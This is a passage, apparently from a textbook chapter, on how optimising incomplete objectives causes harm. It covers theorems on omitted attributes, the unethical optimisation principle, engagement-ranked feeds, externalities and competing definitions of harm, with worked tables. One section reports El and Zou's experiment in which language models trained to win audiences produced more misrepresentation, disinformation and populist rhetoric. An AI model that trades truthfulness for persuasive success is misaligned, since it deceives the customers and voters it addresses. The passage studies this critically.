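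With roots, the designer still ends up better off than at the start, but with logarithms the loss can grow without limit. A logarithm suits a good that people cannot do without, such as drinking water, because its value falls steeply as the quantity approaches zero. In the logarithmic case, the situation is back to its starting value once $b$ has fallen to about 0.1. Between the rows for 9.9 and 9.99, the objective improves by less than 1 per cent while $b$ falls by 90 per cent.

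The objective rises in every row, as the proxy scores did in the reward-model experiments. But here the system measures $a$ exactly, and $a$ really is good.

### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, each with a lowest possible level. A state of the world is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute, so improving any attribute uses up resources and letting one get worse frees them. People's true utility $U(s)$ also increases with every attribute. The designer gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

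Their first theorem is that if the robot settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Suppose some omitted attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, which the robot could use to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state was not final. The result holds however much people care about the omitted attribute, because how much they care doesn't affect what the robot does.

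The lowest level of an attribute might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is worse than any level of utility one cares to name, say $u$:

- For every $u$, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least $u$ is *compact*, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this loosely as a world that becomes either impossible or undesirable if anyone pushes it too far in any direction.
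- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on $u$.

If both hold, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring true utility down to $u$ or below. The compactness condition is also necessary, because where it fails, a robot can raise some incomplete proxy as high as possible while true utility keeps returning to $u$ or above.

The example with two goods illustrates both conditions. With roots, $b$ cannot fall below zero, so true value stops falling at 3.16 and the second condition fails for any lower level. With logarithms, $\ln b$ has no lower limit, so the loss is unlimited. Suppose instead that true value is $a + b$. Exchanging $b$ for $a$ one unit at a time then leaves the total at 10, however far the exchange goes. If quantities could be negative, 1,000 of $a$ and −990 of $b$ would fit the budget and be as good as any other way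 to use it. The set of acceptable states is then unbounded, so the first condition fails and leaving out $b$ does no harm.

Diminishing returns are what usually make the first condition true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the condition holds, given two technical assumptions about the form of $U$ and $C$. In the example with roots, when $a$ is 9 and $b$ is 1, a small amount of budget is worth three times as much in $b$ as in $a$. The system moves it to $a$ regardless.

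The paper applies the model to a recommender system. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the objective. Maximising their sum leaves about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers choose. The loss is limited in this case because pushing well-being below zero would free no further resources.

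The theorem is about the long run. It assumes that the robot continues until no improvement is left and that nobody revises the objective, and it does not establish how soon the damage begins. It also assumes that letting any omitted attribute get worse always helps the objective, which is false for many systems. For example, a chess program at full strength cannot improve its moves by reducing its opponent's savings. The assumption is much more plausible for a system that can influence how people spend their money or free time.

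Designers can also change an objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can keep utility rising if the designer always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the system never wastes resources. When $a$ is 9 and $b$ is 1, the designer could switch the objective to $b$. The system would then move towards 5 of each, but the designer would have to step in again at that point, or the system would carry on until it had used up $a$. The world must therefore change slowly enough for people to react. The no-waste assumption matters too. Without it, the robot might destroy a great deal of $b$ for a minute gain in $a$, and the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that holds every omitted attribute fixed, an idea related to impact penalties.)

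### How a few bad strategies become a likely choice

In the two-good example, the harm arises gradually. But a system may instead choose one strategy from a long list in which most are harmless and a few are harmful. In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) work out how likely the system is to choose a harmful one. One of their cases is motor insurance. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several insurers had quoted a fictitious driver named Mohammed Smith appreciably higher premiums than one named John Smith, with all other details identical. A system that searches for the most profitable pricing rule could easily arrive at one like this.

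Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if stakeholders might impose a penalty, such as a fine or a boycott, once they understand it. They write the true return of a strategy $s$ as

$$T(s) = A(s) - C(s) + Q(s),$$

where $A$ is the apparent return, which the system maximises, $C$ is the cost of penalties, which is zero for ethical strategies, and $Q$ is any other error in the system's forecast. (This $C$ has nothing to do with the resource constraint above.) Their principle is that a system that maximises returns is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective allows sufficiently for the penalties.

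Let $\eta$ be the share of strategies that are unethical and $p_U$ the chance that the system picks one. The *unethical odds ratio* compares the odds under optimisation with the odds of a random pick:

$$\Upsilon = \frac{p_U}{1-p_U} \div \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If 5 per cent of strategies are unethical, the odds that a random pick is unethical are 1 to 19. An odds ratio of 10 raises these odds to 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29, or about 35 per cent. If only 1 per cent are unethical, the same odds ratio gives a probability of about 9 per cent.

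The ratio exceeds 1 because the returns the system uses leave out penalties. Beale and colleagues assume that unethical strategies do about as well as ethical ones after penalties, so the apparent returns of unethical strategies, before penalties, must be higher on average. These returns will also vary more than those of ethical strategies, since penalties vary. Beale and colleagues write $\Delta$ for the difference in average apparent return and $\gamma$ for the proportional difference in spread.

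How much these differences matter depends on the shape of the distribution. If returns are normally distributed, the most profitable ethical strategies bunch closely together, and a small advantage is enough to beat them all. As the number of strategies grows, the chance of picking an unethical one approaches 100 per cent, however small $\eta$ is. If returns are fat-tailed, a single extraordinary strategy usually towers over the rest. An advantage of half a unit hardly matters next to it, and most extraordinary strategies come from the larger, ethical group. For tails that follow a power law with index $\nu$ (a higher index means a thinner tail), the odds ratio settles at

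$$\Upsilon^* = (1+\gamma)^{\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 7$, a 5 per cent wider spread gives an odds ratio of 1.4, and a 50 per cent wider spread gives 17, so fat tails protect only if the spreads are similar. These fat tails are in the returns, unlike those in the previous section, which were in the measurement error and made hard selection dangerous.

Beale and colleagues also simulated a choice among 10,000 strategies, a tenth of which were unethical. The table gives the chance that the most profitable strategy was unethical.

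| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal returns | Moderately fat tails | Very fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% | 12% |
| Spread 20% wider | 54% | 34% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 50% | 21% |

If returns are normally distributed and those of unethical strategies are more widely spread, the best unethical strategies eventually overtake the best ethical ones as the number of strategies grows, even if the average unethical strategy earns less. The average may be lower because many unethical strategies are bad business. Insulting customers, for example, is unethical in most people's eyes and earns nothing. Beale and colleagues also think that a small unethical change could make almost any ethical strategy slightly more profitable. Their model is weaker in treating each strategy's return as independent. Similar pricing rules earn similar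 returns, so 10,000 rules may amount to far fewer separate chances to find something objectionable.

When reviewing every strategy by hand would cost too much, auditors can use the principle to start with those that have the highest apparent returns. The unethical strategies should be concentrated among these, which are also the ones the system is most likely to adopt.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

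In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training language models for competitive success, with truth left out of the objective, affects their truthfulness. Two small models with freely available weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates based on their biographies, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

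Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience of 20 people with different personas. For each item, the audience read two messages, commented on them and picked one. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience had picked. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages from before and after training for harmful content, and human evaluators validated GPT-4o's accuracy. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout.

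These are the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the untrained one in 55 per cent of comparisons.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Type of harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
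| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also found that both models produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Across all the measures, harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons for each training method. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

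The abstract expresses the harms as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, but from a low base, and more than 95 per cent of the posts still contained none. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with that rise had a sales gain of 5.9 points.

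The optimisation pressure in this experiment was low. The models trained on the better of two messages, with only one pass through the data. A company that tested thousands of messages on real customers would apply far more pressure, but these figures don't show how much more deception would follow.

El and Zou describe their findings as a trade-off between success and safety, but two of the results do not fit that description. When Qwen learned only to imitate winning sales pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent while its win rate changed by less than a tenth of a point. Llama gained more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation. Since the comparison is with models that had not been retrained, some of the change may come from the retraining itself and not from what the audience liked. A designer who wanted to justify the extra deception by pointing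 to higher sales would first have to show that the deception contributed to them.

There is some evidence that the gains are real. In 925 comparisons, El and Zou asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the one from the Llama model trained with text feedback 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly its success rate with the simulated audience. El and Zou did not run this check for votes or social media.

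In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with one that showed the newest posts first. They registered their design in advance, which prevents researchers from picking a favourable analysis afterwards. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said that such posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them.

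The last finding is a failure of the proxy, since engagement did not match what users wanted. Worse feelings about political opponents, however, affect the opponents and public life generally, so they would count as a loss even if users had loved their feeds. Milli and colleagues then tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. That reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with views they already held. Replacing the objective fixed one omission and possibly introduced another, as one would expect if every objective a platform can measure leaves something out.

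### Costs that fall on outsiders

Beale and colleagues define a strategy as unethical only if somebody might punish it. That definition suits an insurance company's risk managers, but it leaves out anyone who cannot retaliate. A restaurant owner who never learns why customers stopped coming will not sue or organise a boycott, so including expected penalties in the objective would not protect them.

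Economists call a cost of this kind an *externality*, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on third parties. Pollution is the usual example of a negative externality, and the public benefits of scientific research are a positive one. The standard remedies *internalise* the externality, meaning they make the decision-maker take account of it. A carbon tax does this by charging for emissions.

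Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) apply the concept to optimisation in *Rethinking Optimization*. They ask who sets the objective, who else the decision affects, and what mistake led the designers to leave those people out. They discuss three such mistakes and give an example of each.

*Ignorance* means not knowing enough about the system one is optimising. A company wants its staff to spend less time queuing at the water cooler, so it assigns everyone a time slot that minimises total waiting. Queues get shorter, but colleagues no longer run into each other and chat, which was how they built trust and passed on ideas. Nokhiz and colleagues count the employees as outsiders because their interests played no part in the objective and they had no say in it. The company may eventually suffer too, if people become less productive or leave. Fewer casual conversations may also have the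 accidental benefit of more privacy.

*Error* means relying on a false assumption. For example, a company might score job applicants with weights learned from its past hiring decisions, assuming that those decisions were fair and identified the best people. If those decisions were biased, the scores will repeat the bias and harm applicants who had no influence on the system. Nokhiz and colleagues cite Amazon's automated recruiting tool, which turned out to be biased against women.

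The last mistake is putting *short-term interests* first. For example, a company might maximise its quarterly sales through discounts and aggressive marketing. Customers stock up while prices are low and then wait for the next promotion, so later sales fall. Aggressive marketing can also hide problems with a product, which is particularly serious in health care.

These categories describe why an omission happened, but not always an omitted value in the strict sense. If the recruiting tool passes over the best applicants, it has failed at the company's own goal, and the problem is at least partly a bad proxy. The quarterly campaign damages the company's future as well as its customers. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that the classification depends on context and that people may classify the same case differently.

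The remedy still depends on the cause. A company that did not know casual conversation was valuable needs to find out more, perhaps by asking its staff. One that relied on biased records needs to test its assumptions, and more records of the same kind will not help. One that looks only at the current quarter may already have all the relevant facts, but needs to evaluate its results over a longer period.

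All three causes are forms of bad practice, but externalities can occur without anyone making a mistake. The owners of a factory may know exactly who lives downstream and what its waste does to them, and may still dump it in the river because cleaning it up would cost money. More information or testing would not change their decision, since the harm falls on other people.

Whose interests an objective leaves out also depends on who helps choose it. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a board of directors deciding how to use the company's earnings. A board without union representation may conclude that keeping investors happy matters most and pay out dividends, while a board with union members might spend more on wages. Each board could correctly describe its decision as optimal for its own objective.

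### Careless and deliberate omission

Laufer and colleagues distinguish two ways a value can be left out of an objective. An omission is *careless* if the designers failed to think properly about the consequences of their choices, and *deliberate* if they considered the consequences and chose to ignore or conceal them. In their example, a company that makes custom shirts looks for the cheapest source of textiles and calculates that it should switch to a new factory, where working conditions are dangerous. The omission was careless if the designers did not know about the conditions and deliberate if they did.

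The optimisation model cannot show whether a company left out a harm knowingly or because it was unaware of it. Suppose two shirt companies use identical models to minimise the cost of textiles, subject to getting enough fabric on time. They consider the same factories at the same prices, and both models recommend a factory with dangerous working conditions. Only one company knew about the conditions, because it had an inspector's report. An auditor who compared the models line by line would find no difference, since a model contains only what people decided to include, not everything they knew. The auditor would need the inspector's report, emails about it, or testimony from someone who attended a meeting where it was discussed.

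The two categories do not cover every case. A manager who suspects that conditions are bad and avoids asking is not simply careless, but has not considered the consequences either. Laufer and colleagues describe the company that knows and says nothing as malicious, which seems fair, but leaving a value out on purpose can also be innocent. The shirt company might inspect every factory beforehand and list only the safe ones. Working conditions would then be missing from the objective because the company had already dealt with them.

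A deliberate omission is also easy to disguise. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be the solution to some optimisation problem, given a suitable objective and a short enough list of options. A manager who has already settled on the dangerous factory can choose a criterion that favours it, such as price or delivery time, and exclude any option that scores higher. The manager can then truthfully report that the factory was optimal. To detect this, an auditor would need to know whether the model or the decision came first.

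A careless omission can also become a knowing one. The shirt company may sign its contract in March without knowing about the conditions, receive the inspector's report in April and renew the contract in May. Both contracts came from the same model with the same prices, but only the omission in March was careless.

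## What counts as a harm, and compared with what

To call something a *harm*, we usually have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a worker in the dangerous textile factory loses a finger. This is a *bad outcome* for the worker, but that doesn't show that the shirt company harmed anyone by buying there. If the same accident would have happened while the worker was filling another firm's order, the company's choice made no difference to the worker.

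A *forgone benefit* is a good that someone could have provided but did not. The company could have paid for a clinic in the factory's town, but the lack of one leaves the townspeople no worse off than if the company had never come. A *risk of harm* is a chance of ending up worse off. A worker who retires uninjured faced a risk but suffered no harm. Automated systems that decide for thousands of people usually impose risks, because nobody knows in advance whom a decision will hurt.

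### The counterfactual definition

According to the *counterfactual comparative account*, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition of harm and turn it into a formula. They replace "without it" with a specific *default action* $\bar a$, which serves as the baseline. Suppose a person receives action $a$ and the outcome is $y$. Let $U$ measure how good an outcome is for that person, and let $Y_{\bar a}$ be the outcome the default action would have had. Leaving out the person's circumstances to keep the notation short, the *counterfactual harm* is

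$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}.$$

To measure harm, the formula considers each outcome the default action might have had and takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would not have been better off. It then averages these amounts, weighted by probability. It calculates benefit the same way, using how much worse off the person would have been. The expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default.

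Their main example is a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Both therefore have a recovery rate of 80 per cent. If the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated, the results for 100 patients are:

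| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recovers, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Let recovery be worth 1 and death 0. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both have an expected utility of 0.8, so a system that maximises expected utility ranks them equally.

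### A penalty for harm

To separate the treatments, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, so that the system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h].$$

Treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but treatment 2 now scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. The number λ represents *harm aversion*. A system with this objective will cause one more unit of harm only if it gains at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

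A high λ can also rule out a treatment that would save lives. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available. Leaving everyone untreated scores 0.5, which is higher than treatment 2's score of 0.8 − 0.1λ when λ exceeds 3. Of every 100 patients, the system then spares 10 whom the drug would have killed and lets 40 die whom it would have saved. The formula cannot be used to decide whether that is right, because the answer depends on whether benefits to some people can outweigh harms to others.

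Harm can also be reduced with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on trial data, in which the dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose could reduce expected harm, measured against taking none of the drug, by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the average effect.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. The trade cannot harm her, but an assistant that penalises variance never chooses it, because it leaves the variance of her return unchanged. This assistant either multiplies the investment or cancels it, depending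 on the size of the penalty. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, because it does not count losses that Alice would have suffered anyway.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Most machine-learning objectives depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call these *factual* objectives. They prove that, for any factual objective, maximising it can cause needless harm after some change in conditions, meaning that the system may choose an action even though another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining the system under the new conditions does not prevent this. The theorem assumes that there are at least two alternatives to the default action and that people care about outcomes as well as which action they receive.

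Two invented drugs, A and B, each have a recovery rate of 80 per cent in both the north and the south of a country. In both regions, 10 of the 20 patients in every 100 who die on drug B would have lived without treatment. All 20 who die on drug A would have died anyway in the north, but would have lived without treatment in the south. Drug A is therefore less harmful than drug B in the north and more harmful in the south. Because the recovery rates are the same, a factual objective must rank the drugs the same way in both regions, so its ranking will be wrong in at least one of them.

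The theorem shows only that such a change is possible, and a given system may never encounter one. Richens and colleagues prove that an objective with a harm penalty never causes needless harm, but they assume that the system knows the correct causal model. Outcome statistics alone do not provide that model, and the penalty does not help a system that lacks it.

### Nobody sees both outcomes

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not. Since no patient does both, the trial never shows directly who would have been better off with the other option. It can only set limits on their number. The share of patients who die on a treatment but would have lived untreated cannot exceed the share who die on the treatment or the share who recover untreated:

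$$P(\text{harmed}) \le \min\{0.2,\; 0.5\} = 0.2.$$

The upper limit is the same for treatments 1 and 2, and the true share could be zero for either, so the trial data can't show which treatment is more harmful. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in the penalty when the true harm is unknown, so that the system never underestimates it. But both treatments then score 0.8 − 0.2λ and tie again. To tell which is more harmful, doctors need to know how the treatments work, for example from post-mortems that show allergic reactions.

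Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that records from ordinary practice can narrow the range. Suppose 20 per cent of patients would die if everyone got treatment 2, but only 12 per cent die when patients and doctors choose freely between treatment 2 and no treatment. Then at least 8 per cent of patients would die with treatment 2 but survive without it. They add that doctors could use this information directly, by taking account of what a patient would have chosen.

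The same problem affects tests of recommender systems. Suppose an A/B test finds that 50 per cent of users are satisfied with the old feed and 80 per cent with the new one. The average has improved, but up to a fifth of users may have gone from satisfied to dissatisfied. A platform has one advantage over a hospital because it can show the same person both feeds in different weeks, but this works only if the effects of one feed do not carry over into the next week.

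### Harm over a series of decisions

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the harm penalty to systems that make a series of decisions, such as monthly changes to a patient's drugs. The penalty applies to the *harm rate*, the share of people in a given state who do worse than they would have done under a baseline action. The baseline can also be a whole policy, such as doctors' current practice. The method estimates the harm rate for each decision in existing records, subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome, and trains a system on the adjusted outcomes.

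In one example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Choosing surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than with medication. Choosing medication at the second stage reduces the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

Since the records never show both outcomes, Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation ρ between them. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate of action $a$ compared with baseline $a'$ is

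$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a') - r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the average outcome, σ its standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 24 per cent if ρ is 0, 16 per cent if ρ is 0.5 and 1 per cent if ρ is 0.9. The data fit all three equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

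Li and colleagues tested the method on artificial records of 8,916 HIV patients. With β at 5 or 7, the estimated harm rate was 58 to 76 per cent lower than without the penalty, and the average outcome was 13 to 19 per cent lower. They call the outcome "comparable", which seems generous. They also report a harm rate of 26.8 per cent for the unpenalised system at every value of ρ, which is odd because their formula makes the rate depend on ρ.

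### Objections from medical statistics

Sarvet and Stensrud offer a definition that needs no unobservable comparison. A treatment causes *interventionist harm* if its expected utility is lower than that of no treatment, given the relevant facts known about the patient beforehand. By this definition, treatment 2 is not harmful to a patient about whom nothing else is known, because it raises the chance of recovery from 50 to 80 per cent. It would be harmful if a test had shown that the patient was allergic.

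This fits how doctors are judged. If two treatments do equally well in trials, a doctor who prescribes either has met the standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. The definition is awkward when a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a drug, but it applies to the doctor's decision, and the doctor could not have known the reaction would happen.

The main disagreement is over whether a death caused by treatment should count for more than a death caused by disease. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would save. If the two kinds of death count equally, λ, the extra weight given to harm, is zero, and trial data are enough to choose a treatment. The share of patients the drug would kill, which can't be observed, matters only to someone who gives harm extra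 weight. Richens and colleagues give it extra weight because, they say, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but they cite no evidence for this.

Mueller and Pearl, who work on causal inference, objected that a rational decision-maker should not rely on the interventionist approach alone. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that both approaches lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. That is plausible when a test can identify the allergic patients, since both approaches then advise against giving them treatment 2. But their reply does not settle the choice between treatments 1 and 2 when there is no test.

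### Who sets the baseline

So far the baseline has been no treatment. The next table uses the same two treatments and shows how many patients in 100 each option harms under four baselines. It assumes that natural recovery, response to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 are independent.

| Option chosen | Compared with no treatment | Compared with treatment 1 | Compared with treatment 2 | Compared with whatever is best for each patient |
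|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

If the baseline is the best option for each patient, the two treatments are equally harmful and the penalty no longer separates them. Meeting this baseline would also require doctors to know things they cannot know. If the baseline is current practice, the comparison is realistic, but a system that copies a biased practice will count as harmless. Any baseline does no harm compared with itself, so whoever sets it also exempts one option from the penalty.

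Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever uses the formula, and say that the default is a point of comparison and choosing it doesn't imply approval. In one of their examples, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is a friend with no obligation to him, the natural default is that he gets no clubs, and she has only failed to benefit him. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid, the default is that he gets them, and she has harmed him. The default here depends on what Alice owes Bob, so we cannot use the finding of harm to prove that she owed him the clubs.

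### A rival account based on causes

The restaurant from the earlier sections illustrates another problem, which philosophers call *preemption*. Suppose that if the ranking service had not spread the false rumour, a rival app would have shown it to the same people a moment later. The restaurant would have lost the same customers either way, so by the simple counterfactual test, the service did not harm it.

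Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this result by defining harm in terms of causes. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the baseline.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues' test for causes lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The rival app did not spread the rumour. If we hold that fixed and remove the ranking service's post, the restaurant keeps its customers, so the service caused the loss. Richens and colleagues can reach the same conclusion by counting only the effects of the post that do not run through the rival app. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose which effects to count.

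Beckers and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to react, so the car does not alert him and steers into a fence, injuring him. This counts as harm if the default is that Bob is uninjured, but not as *strict harm* if the only alternative was the worse collision. Bob says he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car did strictly harm him, so the verdict depends on which options the modeller includes.

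Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper will shoot if the officer tries, and another will shoot if he does not, so the soldier dies either way. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death, and so as a harm. The causal definition can also exclude real harms. If a thief takes Bob's money and a stranger replaces it, Bob is back at his default utility, so the theft no longer counts as harmful.

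### Baselines for a ranking system

The choice of baseline can determine whether a ranking system's effect counts as a harm or a benefit. Suppose a platform replaces its newest-first feed with one ranked by predicted viewing time, and a restaurant's sales are now $10,000 a week.

| Baseline | Restaurant's weekly sales under the baseline | Verdict on the new feed |
|---|---|---|
| No service at all | $9,000 | Benefit of $1,000 |
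| The old newest-first feed | $11,000 | Harm of $1,000 |
| The feed that is best for the restaurant | $13,000 | Harm of $3,000 |

The platform will prefer the first baseline, and the owner will prefer one of the others. The owner's case is strongest when the baseline is the old feed, which the platform was running. Nobody owes the restaurant the feed that favours it most, so the additional $2,000 in the last row looks more like a forgone benefit than a harm.

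But "current practice" changes every time the platform updates its feed. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use a hypothetical tuberculosis (TB) example to show what can happen when the baseline changes. They rank six outcomes from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant TB, multidrug-resistant TB, latent TB, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

| Treatment | Results |
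|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent TB |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant TB, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant TB, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, so the doctors adopt them. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, so the doctors switch again. Yet at least two thirds of patients are now worse off than with no treatment.

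This rule counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts no more than avoiding a side effect. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which can never produce such a circle. Keeping one baseline also prevents such circles, because the harm penalty then gives each option a single score. A platform that compares each new feed only with the previous one could approve every change and still leave most of its users worse off than they were at the start.

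## The argument that good overall outcomes justify the harm

A platform may accept that its new feed costs a restaurant $1,000 a week compared with the old one, but still defend the feed by arguing that viewers gain more than the restaurant loses. This is the *appeal to overall outcomes*, the defence that a harm is permissible because the total benefit exceeds it.

The defence comes from *consequentialism*, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. The best-known version is *utilitarianism*, which assesses consequences by adding up everyone's welfare. But people who reject consequentialism sometimes use the defence too. For example, few would object to a city closing a road for a month to replace a water main, although the shops on that road lose some trade.

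### Six premises

Written out in full, the defence runs as follows:

1. *Benefit:* the system yields a benefit, B.
2. *Harm:* it causes a harm, H, compared with a suitable baseline.
3. *Scale:* on a common scale, B is greater than H.
4. *Alternatives:* no available design gives a similar benefit with less harm.
5. *Permission:* a harm is permissible if a greater benefit outweighs it.
6. *Entitlement:* the designer is entitled to judge that all this is so, and to act on that judgement.

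Therefore the designer may run the system.

The argument that good overall outcomes justify a harm fails unless no less harmful option would have done as much good and the person who caused the harm had the right to make that choice. People who argue this way often leave out both conditions. A surgeon who operates with dirty instruments may save more patients than the infections kill, but clean instruments would save the same patients and infect fewer. A neighbour who cuts down your tree wrongs you even if the street gains more in sunlight than you lose in shade, because the neighbour had no right to decide that for you.

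### A memo about growth

On 18 June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a vice-president at Facebook, posted an internal memo called "The Ugly". After it leaked in March 2018, The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reprinted it in full. Bosworth wrote that connecting people might help someone find love or let a friend stop a suicide, but might also let bullies drive someone to their death, or lead to someone dying "in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools". He said Facebook connects people anyway because it believes that "anything that allows us to connect more people more often is *de facto* good". He concluded that all of the company's growth work was justified, including "questionable contact importing practices" and wording that kept users easy for their friends to find.

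When the memo leaked, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke a debate and had not agreed with it even at the time. Mark Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, and that the company had never believed the ends justify the means. The memo is therefore poor evidence of what Facebook's managers believed. It is still useful as an argument, because few executives have appealed to overall outcomes so bluntly.

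Bosworth's argument has large gaps. He named a benefit and several harms but did not compare their sizes or ask whether Facebook could have connected nearly as many people with fewer dubious methods.

### A case for imperfect cars

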